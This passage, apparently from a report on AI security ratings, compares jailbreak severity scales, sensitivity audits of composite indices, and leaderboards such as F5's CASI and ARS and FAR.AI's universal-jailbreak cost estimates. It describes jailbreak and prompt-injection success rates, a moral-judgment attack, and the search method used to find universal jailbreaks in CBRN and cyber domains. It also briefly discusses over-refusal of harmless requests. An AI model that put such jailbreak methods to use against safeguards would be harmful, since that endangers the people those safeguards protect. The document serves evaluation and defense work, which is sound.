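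A model scores 1 if some set of weights puts it first or ties it for first. Model A comes first with all the weight on type 1, and model B with all the weight on type 2, so both score 1. No weighted average could put the earlier model, with ASRs of 15% and 40%, ahead of or level with both. Its most favorable weights put 47% on type 1, where models A and B tie. At those weights, it resists 71.8% of attacks and the other two each resist 73.7%, so it scores 71.8/73.7, or 0.97.

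This method gives developers no grounds to complain about the weights, but a model can get a perfect score by being best against one attack type and hopeless against all the others. Builders usually respond by limiting the weights. If type 1 must have at least half the weight, model B's best score falls to 0.99, and only model A of the three still scores 1. But the builder then has to justify the limits, which again means asking experts. Benefit-of-the-doubt scores are most useful for ruling models out, since a score below 1 means that no allowed weights would put the model first.

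### Severity scales for jailbreaks

Software security has a long-established way of turning expert judgment into numbers, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10 based on a fixed list of characteristics. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades a jailbreak by the capabilities an attacker gains, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy.

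These dimensions closely resemble those in a draft that Anthropic had published in July, after the US government lifted export controls that had briefly suspended its Claude Fable 5 model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and that it considered the industry's approach to jailbreaks inconsistent. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and it scores each jailbreak on four axes:

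- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output or a large speedup for experts.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
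- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it.

Apart from that zero rule, the sum lets high scores fully offset low ones. A jailbreak with scores of 4, 0, 1 and 0 has the same total as one with 1, 1, 2 and 1, although the first gives experts dangerous help with a single vulnerability and the second is a mildly useful trick. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, since one of its listed reasons for raising a level is an output so severe that it requires a response even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

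The level also depends on when someone assigns it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating that used these levels as weights would therefore change over time even if no model changed.

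0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks by how many models and vendors they affect and how easily attackers can adapt them to new purposes. The number of models and vendors affected makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. As a weight in a model ranking, however, it is partly circular, because adding a vulnerable model to the table would raise the weight of any attack that defeats it.

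OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to address gaps in CVSS, which was designed for ordinary software. Starlog cites biased hiring decisions and the extraction of training data as harms that CVSS doesn't capture well. Version 0.5 of AIVSS, from 2025, focuses on agents. It averages a flaw's CVSS score with a score for ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy and access to tools, then adjusts the result for the threat. Much of an AIVSS score describes the system under attack, while Anthropic's axes describe a jailbreak technique, so AIVSS comes closer to justifying a weight by exposure.

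### Arithmetic on ordered categories

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021) that the CVSS formula treats its inputs as quantities when they are ordered categories. In version 3.1, for example, a flaw that attackers can exploit over a network gets a factor of 0.85, and one that requires local access gets 0.55. Agreement that the first flaw is worse doesn't establish that it is about one and a half times as bad.

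Numeric codings that keep low, medium and high in order can still rank the same two flaws differently. Suppose one flaw is rated high on one characteristic and low on another, and a second flaw is rated medium on both. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both flaws total 4. Coding them as 1, 2 and 5 puts the first flaw ahead, 6 to 4, while 1, 3 and 4 puts the second ahead, 6 to 5.

According to the CVSS specification, the formula approximates a ranking of severity by the experts who maintain the system, so the numbers don't have to be true quantities as long as they reproduce that ranking. For version 4.0, released in 2023, the maintainers sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them, and derived scores from the resulting order. This is a decent defense of using CVSS to sort flaws, but it doesn't justify averaging the scores or multiplying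 them by success rates, because the distance between a 4 and a 6 still has no fixed meaning.

The AI schemes inherit the problem to different degrees. AIVSS 0.5 averages a CVSS score with a total of category scores, so it has the problem twice. Snyk's rating multiplies an impact score from 0 to 9 by a success rate, which assumes that an impact of 8 is four times as bad as an impact of 2. *CyberDualEval* calls its four levels ordinal, and they are safe to use for sorting.

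Anthropic may be justified in adding scores across axes, because it intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If one step on any axis multiplied the risk by the same factor, adding the scores would be equivalent to multiplying the risks. But somebody would have to show that a step in discoverability multiplies risk as much as a step in capability gain.

"Several times" is also too vague for a weight. Suppose one model fails against 5% of critical (CJS-4) attacks and 60% of medium (CJS-2) ones, while another fails against 10% and 20%. If each level is twice as serious as the last, critical attacks get four times the weight of medium ones, and the second model looks safer, with a weighted failure rate of 12% compared with 16% for the first. If each level is four times as serious, critical attacks get sixteen times the weight, and the first model looks safer, with a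 rate of 8.2% compared with 10.6% for the second.

Spring and colleagues' alternative for software flaws is a decision tree that takes categories as inputs and outputs a recommended action instead of a number. A buyer could do the same with models, for example by rejecting any model that fails too many critical attacks before comparing the rest. This avoids the arithmetic, but it introduces the sharp cut-offs of any pass/fail rule.

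### How far experts agree

Even a well-designed scale is of limited use if experts rate the same attack differently, as they often do with software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings for several common kinds of vulnerability. When 59 of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% changed their severity ratings. So some of the disagreement between experts is probably noise in each expert's own judgment, which a larger panel would average out.

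There is less evidence on AI attacks, but it suggests that agreement depends on what people are asked to rate. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of what an agent did, such as sending data to an attacker. Its judges agreed far more than judges in earlier work who had graded how fully a chatbot's text complied with a harmful request. An agent's action leaves a record, while the usefulness of a harmful paragraph depends on who reads it. This is some reason to trust severity weights more for agents than for chatbots, though judges who agree closely can all be making the same mistake.

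Raters disagree more sharply when they have something at stake. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI developers listen to outside researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers, so the account is well informed but comes from one side of the dispute. Because developers have a reason to rate flaws in their own models low and researchers have a reason to rate their discoveries high, a rating's builder should collect severity judgments before anyone knows which models fail against which attacks.

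## Audits of established indices: how rankings are tested and what the tests found

When experts disagree about weights, an index's builder can recalculate the ranking with each expert's weights and see which positions change. Auditors of country and university indices vary all the doubtful choices at once, including the aggregation rule and the list of components. According to Greco and colleagues, most composite indicators have no such test, and some others have only a partial one.

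The auditor lists every choice that a competent index builder could have made differently, then gives each choice a set of defensible options and each option a probability. A computer picks one option per choice at random, calculates the ranking, and repeats the process a few thousand times. This Monte Carlo simulation gives each entrant a distribution of ranks instead of a single rank.

Suppose an auditor repeatedly recalculates the ranking of models A and B, each time drawing the weight on type 1 uniformly from 40% to 60% and choosing the arithmetic or geometric mean of the resistance rates with equal probability. Under the arithmetic mean, model A leads when type 1 has more than 47% of the weight, which covers 64% of the range. Under the geometric mean, it leads only when type 1 has more than 57%, which covers 13% of the range. Model A therefore ranks first in about 38% of the recalculations,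 although it has the higher equally weighted arithmetic mean.

That 38% comes from an uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the ranks vary. A sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices cause the variation. Greco and colleagues note that many auditors do only the uncertainty analysis, so an index's builders learn that a rank is unstable but not which decision to reconsider.

### Sobol indices

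The usual tools for sensitivity analysis are two indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let $Y$ be the result of interest, such as one model's rank, and let $X_i$ be the option picked for choice $i$. The first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The first-order sensitivity index of choice $i$ is the share of the variance in rank that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on that choice. To calculate it, the auditor holds choice $i$ at one option, averages the rank over all the other choices, and repeats this for each option. The more these averages differ, the higher the sensitivity index. Paruolo and colleagues' main effect has the same formula, with the components of the composite index in place of the builder's choices.

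The total-effect index is

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the choices except $i$. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on everything except choice $i$. For the audit of models A and B, the two indices are as follows.

| Choice | First-order index | Total-effect index |
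|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Weight on type 1 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.74. The other 0.26 is interaction, the variance that comes from the two choices in combination. Switching from one mean to the other changes the order only if the weight on type 1 is between 47% and 57%, so the effect of switching depends on the weight. The total effects add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

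A builder who has time to settle only one disputed choice should settle the one with the highest first-order index. A choice with a low first-order index can still affect rankings, because an option might raise a model's rank under one aggregation rule and lower it under another, so that the effects cancel in the average. According to the OECD handbook, a builder can safely fix a choice at any option only if its total-effect index is zero.

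The method takes little computation for rankings. With $k$ choices, it needs $n(k+2)$ recalculations, where $n$ is in the hundreds or thousands, so six choices and an $n$ of 1,000 require 8,000. However, it cleanly separates the effects of individual choices from their interactions only if the auditor picks the options independently of one another.

### The Technology Achievement Index

The OECD handbook applies all this to the Technology Achievement Index, using the 23 countries it ranked by three different rules. The auditors varied five choices and measured the average number of places by which countries moved from their official ranks,

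$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\big|\text{official rank}_c - \text{new rank}_c\big|,$$

where $M$ is the number of countries. The indices in the table are shares of the variance in $R$.

| Choice | Options | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Min-max, z-scores or raw values | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Indicators | All eight, or any seven | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Aggregation rule | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean or pairwise comparison | 0.245 | 0.425 |
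| Weighting method | Budget allocation, analytic hierarchy process or benefit of the doubt | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Expert | Any one of 20 | 0.068 | 0.402 |

Countries moved almost three places on average. Under pairwise comparison, the average shift reached nine places in some recalculations. Sweden's rank varied least and South Korea's varied most, and countries near the top and bottom generally moved less than those in the middle. The auditors concluded that if the options they tested reflected real disagreement among experts, the index wasn't a robust measure of technological achievement.

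Interactions account for half of the variance. The weighting method explains only 4% by itself but has a total effect of 33%, partly because it determines whether the choice of expert matters. Of the three methods, only benefit-of-the-doubt weighting doesn't use experts. Greco and colleagues report that most of the 20 experts gave conflicting answers when asked in a different way.

The rank of the Netherlands, officially sixth, depended on the combination of aggregation rule and weighting method. It ranked about sixth when the auditors used the geometric mean with budget allocation, and about sixteenth when they used pairwise comparison with the analytic hierarchy process. Leaving out the royalties indicator lowered its rank under every aggregation rule.

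The effect on the ranking also depends on which indicator the auditors leave out. Removing telephones and electricity from the original index, with equal weights on the remaining six indicators, left 18 of the 23 countries in the same position and moved the other five by at most two places.

In a second analysis, the auditors assumed that everyone had agreed on the arithmetic mean. They also added countries with missing data, for a total of 72, and varied how they filled the gaps. The ranking was much more stable than in the first analysis. The weighting method had a total effect of 0.62 and the choice of expert 0.59, while the method of filling gaps had a total effect of only 0.005. One such method gave Malaysia an unrealistic 234 patents per million people, but this hardly affected its rank.

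The handbook therefore advises builders to agree on the aggregation rule first, and suggests letting the index's purpose guide that choice. For a security rating, that means deciding which attacker the score describes before debating whether a type should be weighted 45% or 50%.

Normalization had almost no effect in either analysis, although it can decide the order of models A and B. A Sobol index measures a choice's share of the total variance, and these auditors also varied several other choices with much larger effects. If a rating's builder had already settled the rule and the weights, the same normalization options could account for all the remaining variance.

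### University rankings

Saisana and D'Hombres (2008), in *Higher Education Rankings*, audited the two best-known world university rankings of the time for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The rankings came from the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES), a British newspaper, and Shanghai's Jiao Tong University. The audit covered the 88 universities that were in both the THES top 200 and the Jiao Tong top 100 in 2007.

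Each ranking was a weighted average of six indicators. Saisana and D'Hombres kept all six or dropped one at a time, which gave seven lists of indicators. They combined these with four sets of weights (the original ones, equal ones, and two derived from the data) and three aggregation rules (the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and a Borda count). One of the data-derived sets, the benefit-of-the-doubt weights, worked only with the arithmetic mean, so each list had ten versions and each ranking had 70 scenarios. This was few enough to calculate them all instead of drawing a random sample.

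For 59 of the 88 universities, the middle 90% of ranks across the THES scenarios spanned at least 22 places. The table shows some of these universities, with ranks counted among the 88.

| University | Original rank | Middle 90% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 10 | 2–25 |
| Duke | 13 | 8–60 |
| Stanford | 18 | 4–37 |
| Kyoto | 24 | 22–63 |
| Basel | 68 | 25–83 |
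| Oslo | 88 | 58–88 |

Harvard stayed in the top five in every scenario, Oxford in 90% and Cambridge in 81%. Yale had tied with Oxford and Cambridge for second place, but it made the top five in only 36%. The top five in the Shanghai ranking were more stable, and each stayed in the top five in over 80% of the scenarios. Most of the universities whose ranks were unstable had middling scores on most indicators.

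The audit also shows that an indicator's effective weight can differ from its nominal weight. The THES gave 20% of the weight each to the ratio of teachers to students and to citations per faculty member. Dropping the teacher-student ratio moved the median university eight places, while dropping citations moved it three.

Saisana and D'Hombres then pooled the twelve indicators from both rankings. The choice of method mattered much less, though about 50 universities still had ranges of possible ranks too wide to assign a meaningful one. Some of the improvement probably comes just from having more indicators, because dropping one out of twelve is a smaller change than dropping one out of six.

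*Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011), a later paper on the same two rankings, found that conclusions about single universities or countries were unsound, but that comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, were more robust.

### How far the weights can move

For a weighted average, an auditor can calculate exactly how far the weights have to move before two entrants change places. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, start from the index's own weights, $w^0$, and mix in a share $\varepsilon$ of some other weights $v$:

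$$w = (1-\varepsilon)\,w^0 + \varepsilon\, v.$$

Here $v$ can be any set of weights, including 100% on one component. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ allows only the original weights, and setting $\varepsilon = 1$ allows any weights.

Let $g$ be the leader's advantage at the original weights, and let $c$ be the other entrant's largest advantage on any single component. The weights that hurt the leader most put everything on that component. Its advantage is then $(1-\varepsilon)g - \varepsilon c$, which reaches zero when $\varepsilon$ equals

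$$r = \frac{g}{g+c}.$$

Up to that point, no choice of $v$ reverses the order. If the leader dominates the other entrant, $r$ is 1.

Model A leads model B by 1 point at equal weights, and model B's largest advantage is 17 points, so $r$ is 1/18, or 5.6%. The weight on type 1 can therefore fall by only 5.6% of its value, from 50% to the crossover weight of 47.2%. With two attack types, $r$ only restates the crossover, but with ten it replaces a complicated boundary between sets of weights with a single number. The order can't reverse as long as every component keeps at least a fraction $1-r$ of its original weight.

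Foster and colleagues applied this to the 2004 Human Development Index, which gave health, education and living standards a third of the weight each.

| Comparison | Lead in the index | Largest disadvantage on one component | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | None | 100% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031 | 27.9% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037 | 14.3% |

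Iceland stays ahead of the United States as long as each component has at least 24% of the weight. The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will survive a change in weights. Australia leads Sweden by as much as Ireland leads Canada, but no weights can put Sweden ahead of Australia, while a modest shift toward health puts Canada ahead of Ireland.

Among the top ten countries, only four of the 45 pairs had an order that no weights could reverse, compared with about 70% of pairs among all 177 countries. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in an earlier paper also titled *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, found far lower shares for other indices, including 6.5% for the ten-part Index of Economic Freedom.

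They also calculated the share of country pairs that no weights could reverse in three versions of the Environmental Performance Index, which all give countries the same scores. The share was 47.4% when they divided the index into two parts, 4.2% with six parts, and 1.5% with ten. The two-part version looks more robust because it keeps the weights within each part fixed. Similarly, a security rating that lets only the single-turn and multi-turn weights vary will seem more robust than one that also lets the weights of the techniques within each vary.

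The Human Development Index does so well on tests of its weights largely because its components rise and fall together. An index made of three copies of one indicator would pass any such test. Greco and colleagues repeat the OECD handbook's warning that a robust index isn't necessarily a sensible one.

### Who decides what is defensible

The main objection to these audits is that the auditor's own choices can change the result. Weights of 40% to 60% on type 1 put model A first in 38% of recalculations, while weights of 45% to 75% would put it first in 76%. An auditor who accepted only the arithmetic mean, with weights of 48% to 60%, could truthfully report that model A always ranks first.

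The published audits have the same weakness. Of the 70 scenarios for each university ranking, 60 leave out an indicator, and so do eight out of nine recalculations in the first audit of the Technology Achievement Index. Someone who considers academic reputation essential to a university ranking wouldn't accept a scenario without it. Saisana and D'Hombres also set the 22-place cut-off themselves because there was no established one. Even so, their results don't depend entirely on odd scenarios. Weighting all six THES indicators equally, while keeping the arithmetic mean, moved a tenth of the universities by 17 places or more.

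An auditor can partly answer the objection by publishing every option with its results. A reader who rejects the geometric mean can then ignore the scenarios that use it, much as the second audit of the Technology Achievement Index did. Publishing only the median rank would hide the disagreement again.

The auditor can also justify the range of weights before looking at the results. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argue that earlier tests gave too little guidance on which alternative weights to use. They start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component. People who can't agree on whether prompt injection deserves 60% or 70% may still agree that it deserves at least half. In the two-model example, the ranking switches when type 1 has a weight of 47%, so a minimum of 45% allows either model to win the weighted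 average, while a minimum of 48% guarantees that model A wins. Someone who has already seen the results can therefore choose a minimum that favors the model they prefer.

Greco and colleagues describe stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis, which uses all possible weights and reports each entrant's probability of taking each rank. These probabilities still depend on how the builder groups the attacks. Splitting type 2 into three subtypes with unchanged rates cuts the share of possible weights under which model A ranks first from 53% to 15%, because type 1 then gets a quarter of the weight on average instead of half.

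Reporting which entrants dominate others doesn't require a range of weights or any probabilities. Foster and colleagues show that dominance also survives any rescaling that keeps the entrants in the same order on each component, so disputes about normalization don't affect it. But dominance does depend on which components are included. Adding one attack type on which the dominated model does better ends the dominance, and when the list of components is long, few dominance pairs may be left, as in the Environmental Performance Index.

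## What running leaderboards choose, and how their rankings move

A live AI security leaderboard can replace its attacks every month, so its ranking can change even when its weights stay the same. An audit of a country index, by contrast, mostly keeps the data fixed and varies the weights and rules.

The leaderboards differ in what they measure. F5 Labs publishes two rankings each month, one by its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) and one by its Agentic Resistance Score (ARS). FAR.AI estimates how many dollars an attacker must spend to find a reliable jailbreak, and 0DIN counts successful exploits. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* presents AILuminate, which gives grades such as "Poor".

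| Rating | Attacks | Result | What the publisher discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 CASI | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Score, higher is safer | Factors, but no formula |
| F5 ARS | Multi-step attacks by autonomous agents | Score from 0 to 100, higher is safer | Factors, but no formula |
| FAR.AI | Fixed jailbreaks in five dangerous domains | Dollars, higher is safer | Formula, judge errors and sensitivity tests |
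| 0DIN | Exploits validated by researchers | Success rate, lower is safer | Attempts and successes |
| AILuminate | Artificial single prompts | Grade | Grades and a list of limitations |

### What goes into CASI and ARS

CalypsoAI, a security company that F5 has since bought, designed CASI because a plain attack success rate (ASR) counts every attack equally. CalypsoAI's *Model Security Leaderboards* (2025) describes two hypothetical models with the same ASR. A simple request breaks the smaller model, while only sophisticated attacks break the larger one. CASI is supposed to rate the larger model as more secure.

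CASI uses three factors. Severity is the potential impact of a successful attack, and complexity is how sophisticated the attack is. The "defensive breaking point" is the easiest way through a model's defenses, taking into account the computing power an attacker needs. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* gives much the same account, but neither article provides a formula or numerical weights.

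The missing weights could easily decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a rating tests equal numbers of simple and complex attacks. One model fails 30% of the simple ones and 10% of the complex ones, and another does the reverse, so both have an ASR of 20%. If a successful simple attack counts three times as much as a complex one, because more people can carry it out, the first model's weighted failure rate is 25% and the second's is 15%. If complex attacks count three times as much instead, because they produce the most harmful output, the two results swap. CASI considers both complexity and severity, and outsiders can't tell which counts more when they conflict.

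The breaking point adds something like a worst-case rule. A single successful attack that takes little effort could lower a model's score no matter how well the model resists other attacks. The size of that penalty is also unknown.

ARS measures what a team of attacking agents needs to compromise a system built on the model. F5 lists three parts: how sophisticated the attacker has to be, how long the system resists attack, and whether failed attacks reveal anything useful for the next attempt. An ASR doesn't measure the last part. A model that blocks every attack could presumably still lose points if its refusals reveal how its filters work.

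Some outside evidence supports CASI. F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes a study in which a single-turn jailbreak succeeded 71.3% of the time on average across 26 models. It succeeded least often, 35% of the time, on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was then among the leaders on CASI. A month later, however, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) described an attack on models' moral judgment with nearly the opposite pattern. It worked 89.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored 95.40 on CASI in March, but only 44.8% of the time on the small Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers who devised the attack think that larger models are more likely to reason within whatever rule they are given. CASI therefore predicts resistance to some new attacks better than others.

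### Combining the two scores

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the CASI table with 98.01 and GPT-5.4 Mini led the ARS table with 92.33. F5 Labs doesn't combine the two into an overall security score. Each table lists ten models, but only four appear in both, so readers can combine the published scores for only those four.

| Model | CASI | ARS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.40 | 90.61 |
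| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.18 | 84.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 92.37 | 92.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.68 | 87.48 |

Haiku 4.5 is 5.03 points better than GPT-5.4 Mini on CASI and 1.72 points worse on ARS. In a weighted average of the two scores, Haiku therefore leads Mini when CASI has more than $1.72/(1.72+5.03)$, or about 25%, of the weight. Haiku beats Qwen and Nano on both scores, and Mini beats Nano on both, so no weighting changes those rankings. Qwen passes Nano when CASI has more than 65% of the weight and passes Mini at about 90%.

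The leader among these four is fairly robust to changes in weighting. A buyer has to weight agent attacks three times as heavily as ordinary prompts before Mini comes out ahead. The hypothetical coding agent described earlier, with 95% of its weight on indirect injection, might meet that threshold.

The exact 25% crossover is not very meaningful because a point of CASI and a point of ARS measure different things. Rescaling each score by its range in the August top ten lowers the crossover only slightly, to 23%, but a different scale for attacker sophistication could move it much further.

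The missing scores matter more. Fable 5 isn't in the ARS top ten, where the lowest score is 83.09. If F5 tested Fable 5 and it scored too low to make the list, its ARS is at most 83.09, and Haiku has the better average unless CASI gets more than 92% of the weight. But if F5 hadn't published an ARS for Fable 5, the score could be anything. With equal weights, Fable 5 would need an ARS above 90.00 to beat Haiku.

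A model's absence from the table is weak evidence that it scored low. Claude Sonnet 5 led the ARS table in July with 98.26 and was missing in August. GPT-5 Mini had an ARS of exactly 90.08 in both March and June but was missing in April and May, when that score would have put it in the top ten. The CASI table has similar gaps. In August 2025 it had only nine rows and left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have ranked third with either its July or its September score.

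Filling a gap with zero, or with the tenth-place score, would penalize some models for F5's publishing schedule. Comparing only the four models with both scores avoids that but leaves out Fable 5, which may be the most secure model on the leaderboard. The safest approach is to consider every value a missing score could take and report which comparisons hold for all of them. CalypsoAI offered results for all its tested models to customers of its testing product, so some of the gaps are a commercial choice.

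### The same model in different months

The four models also appear in every CASI top ten from May to August 2026.

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

GPT-5.4 Nano lost almost 17 points in June and had regained them all by August. A reader who looked only at Nano's scores might think OpenAI had weakened the model and then repaired it. F5 Labs encourages readers to attribute score changes to the models themselves by describing Qwen's models in its June notes as "surrendering" ten to eighteen points.

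But Qwen3.5-397B is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and a downloaded copy doesn't change from month to month. Its score still fell and rose almost exactly in step with Nano's. The simplest explanation is that F5's test got harder for these models in June and easier in August. The test certainly changes, because F5 adds more than 10,000 attack prompts a month. The company hosting Qwen for the tests could also have changed its software or settings, but that wouldn't explain why the score of OpenAI's model moved with Qwen's.

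Nano's ARS hardly moved in the meantime. It was 87.22 in May, 88.22 in July and 87.48 in August, so whatever happened to CASI didn't affect the agent tests.

A harder test can change a ranking if it lowers some scores more than others. From May to June, Nano lost 16.8 points and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.2. Mini went from 4.4 points behind Nano to 8.2 points ahead, and rose from tenth place to fourth even though its own score fell. Adding attacks that hurt one model more than another has the same effect as giving those attacks more weight, except that no formula shows the change.

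New attacks don't always change the ranking. In August 2025, CalypsoAI used AI agents for the first time to generate all 10,000 of its attack prompts, and the average CASI score dropped by 12.5%. The eight models in both the July and August top tens kept the same order. The new attacks mostly lowered the scores of models that were already weak. The leader, Claude Sonnet 4, lost less than one point, while Llama 3.1 405B lost almost seven.

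Models lower on the board can move much further. Grok 4.3's CASI rose from 16.25 in July 2026 to 70.28 in August, and the open-weight GLM-5.2's rose from 46.58 to 74.65. F5 Labs' August commentary compares xAI's new Grok 4.5, at 45.20, with Grok 4.3's August score and finds a large decline. Grok 4.5's score would be a 29-point improvement over Grok 4.3's July score. The same-month comparison is clearly better, because both models presumably faced the same attacks. It is also consistent with FAR.AI's random search, which found more reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

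ARS has the reverse problem, because its scores can be out of date. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an ARS of exactly 87.34 in twelve consecutive editions, from July 2025 to June 2026, while its CASI moved by several points, so F5 almost certainly carried the old ARS result forward. An ARS table can therefore mix this month's results for new models with year-old results for others, and the attacking agents may have improved in between.

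These movements make small leads hard to trust. In August, Fable 5 led Sonnet 5 by 0.39 points. If CASI were a plain resistance rate from 10,000 independent prompts, the margin of error on that difference would be about 0.4 points, even if the test stayed the same. In F5 Labs' later edition, only 1.5 points separate third place from ninth.

Educational testers deal with changing exams by repeating some questions each time. F5 could similarly run a fixed set of old attacks every month and publish that score next to the current one. If an open-weight model's score on the fixed set stayed the same while its CASI fell by 15 points, readers would know the new attacks were responsible. The fixed set would gradually become less useful as developers trained against it, but readers could still use it to distinguish most changes in the test from changes in the models.

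### Blending security with usefulness and price

Each F5 table also has a column called the "Risk-to-Performance Ratio" (RTP), which combines security with a model's average result on capability benchmarks. Despite its name, it behaves like a weighted average. F5 gives no formula for it, but

$$\text{RTP} = 0.6 \times \frac{\text{CASI}}{100} + 0.4 \times \text{performance}$$

reproduces all ten values in the August CASI table to two decimal places. With ARS in place of CASI, it reproduces all ten in the ARS table too. A security weight below 59.9% or above 60.2% gets at least one of the 20 wrong, so the weights are almost certainly 60% and 40%. The formula also fits every row of the later edition.

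Under this formula, one point of CASI counts as much as 1.5 points of performance. Claude Opus 5 has a CASI of 94.68 and a performance of 56.3%, while Sonnet 5 has 97.62 and 41.7%. Opus 5 gets the better RTP, 0.79 against 0.75, because its 14.6-point lead in performance outweighs its 2.94-point deficit in security. Sonnet 5 would come out ahead only if security had more than 83% of the weight. Opus 5 could lose 6.8 points of CASI, enough to drop out of the August top ten, before Sonnet 5 matched its RTP.

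Security has a 60% weight in RTP, but performance has more influence on RTP among the ten models in the August CASI table. Their CASI scores span only 8 points, while their performance scores span 43. By the covariance measure, security's effective weight is about 13%, and performance has the other 87%.

That figure applies only to the top ten. CASI scores go as low as 45 across the whole board, so security has more influence there. Even so, RTP can rank a less secure model above a more secure one. GLM-5.2 was 24th of 31 models on CASI, but with a performance of 51.1% it would have an RTP of 0.65, higher than the 0.62 of GPT-5.4 Mini, which was seventh on CASI.

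Anyone choosing a model has to trade some security for usefulness, since a model that refuses everything would be perfectly secure but useless. RTP uses general capability as a proxy for usefulness, but performance on mathematics and science questions doesn't show whether a model will refuse legitimate questions from a hospital's nurses. A rating meant to penalize excessive caution should test harmless requests directly.

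Performance scores also change between editions. In July, F5 praised Sonnet 5 for combining the highest CASI with a performance of 53.4%, and treated this as proof that a model can be secure without being less capable. Its listed performance was 41.7% by August and is 23.2% in the later edition. Sonnet 5 leads that edition on CASI, with 98.00, but comes ninth of ten on RTP. Since July, its CASI has risen by almost 5 points while its RTP has fallen from 0.77 to 0.68. A change of benchmarks could explain the drop in performance. When F5 changed its performance benchmarks in May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance went from 84.5% to 44.4% in a month. The later edition also lists some models with a reasoning setting, such as "Max Effort", so a change of setting could also be the cause.

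The values in F5's remaining column, the "Cost of Security", are consistent with a model's price divided by its CASI as a fraction. For Fable 5, $60/0.9801$ gives the listed 61.22, and for GPT-5.4 Nano, $1.45/0.9168$ gives 1.58. A model with half the security of another gets the same score if it costs half as much. Within the top ten, prices differ about fortyfold and CASI by less than a tenth, so the column almost entirely reflects price. Dividing also assumes that a lower bill can make up for a breach, which may be true of embarrassing text but probably not of stolen medical records.

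### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI rates models by what an attacker would have to spend, so it doesn't have to weight attack types. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They then tried these attacks on models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

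For a given model and domain, each attack has to succeed on half of 8 harmful requests, then on half of another 24, and finally on three quarters of all 72 requests in that domain. An attack that passes all three rounds is called a "universal jailbreak" because an attacker can reuse it for almost any request in the domain. The average cost of a universal jailbreak is roughly the money spent on testing divided by the number found. These were the results in July 2026.

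| Model | Found by random search | Found by expert | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

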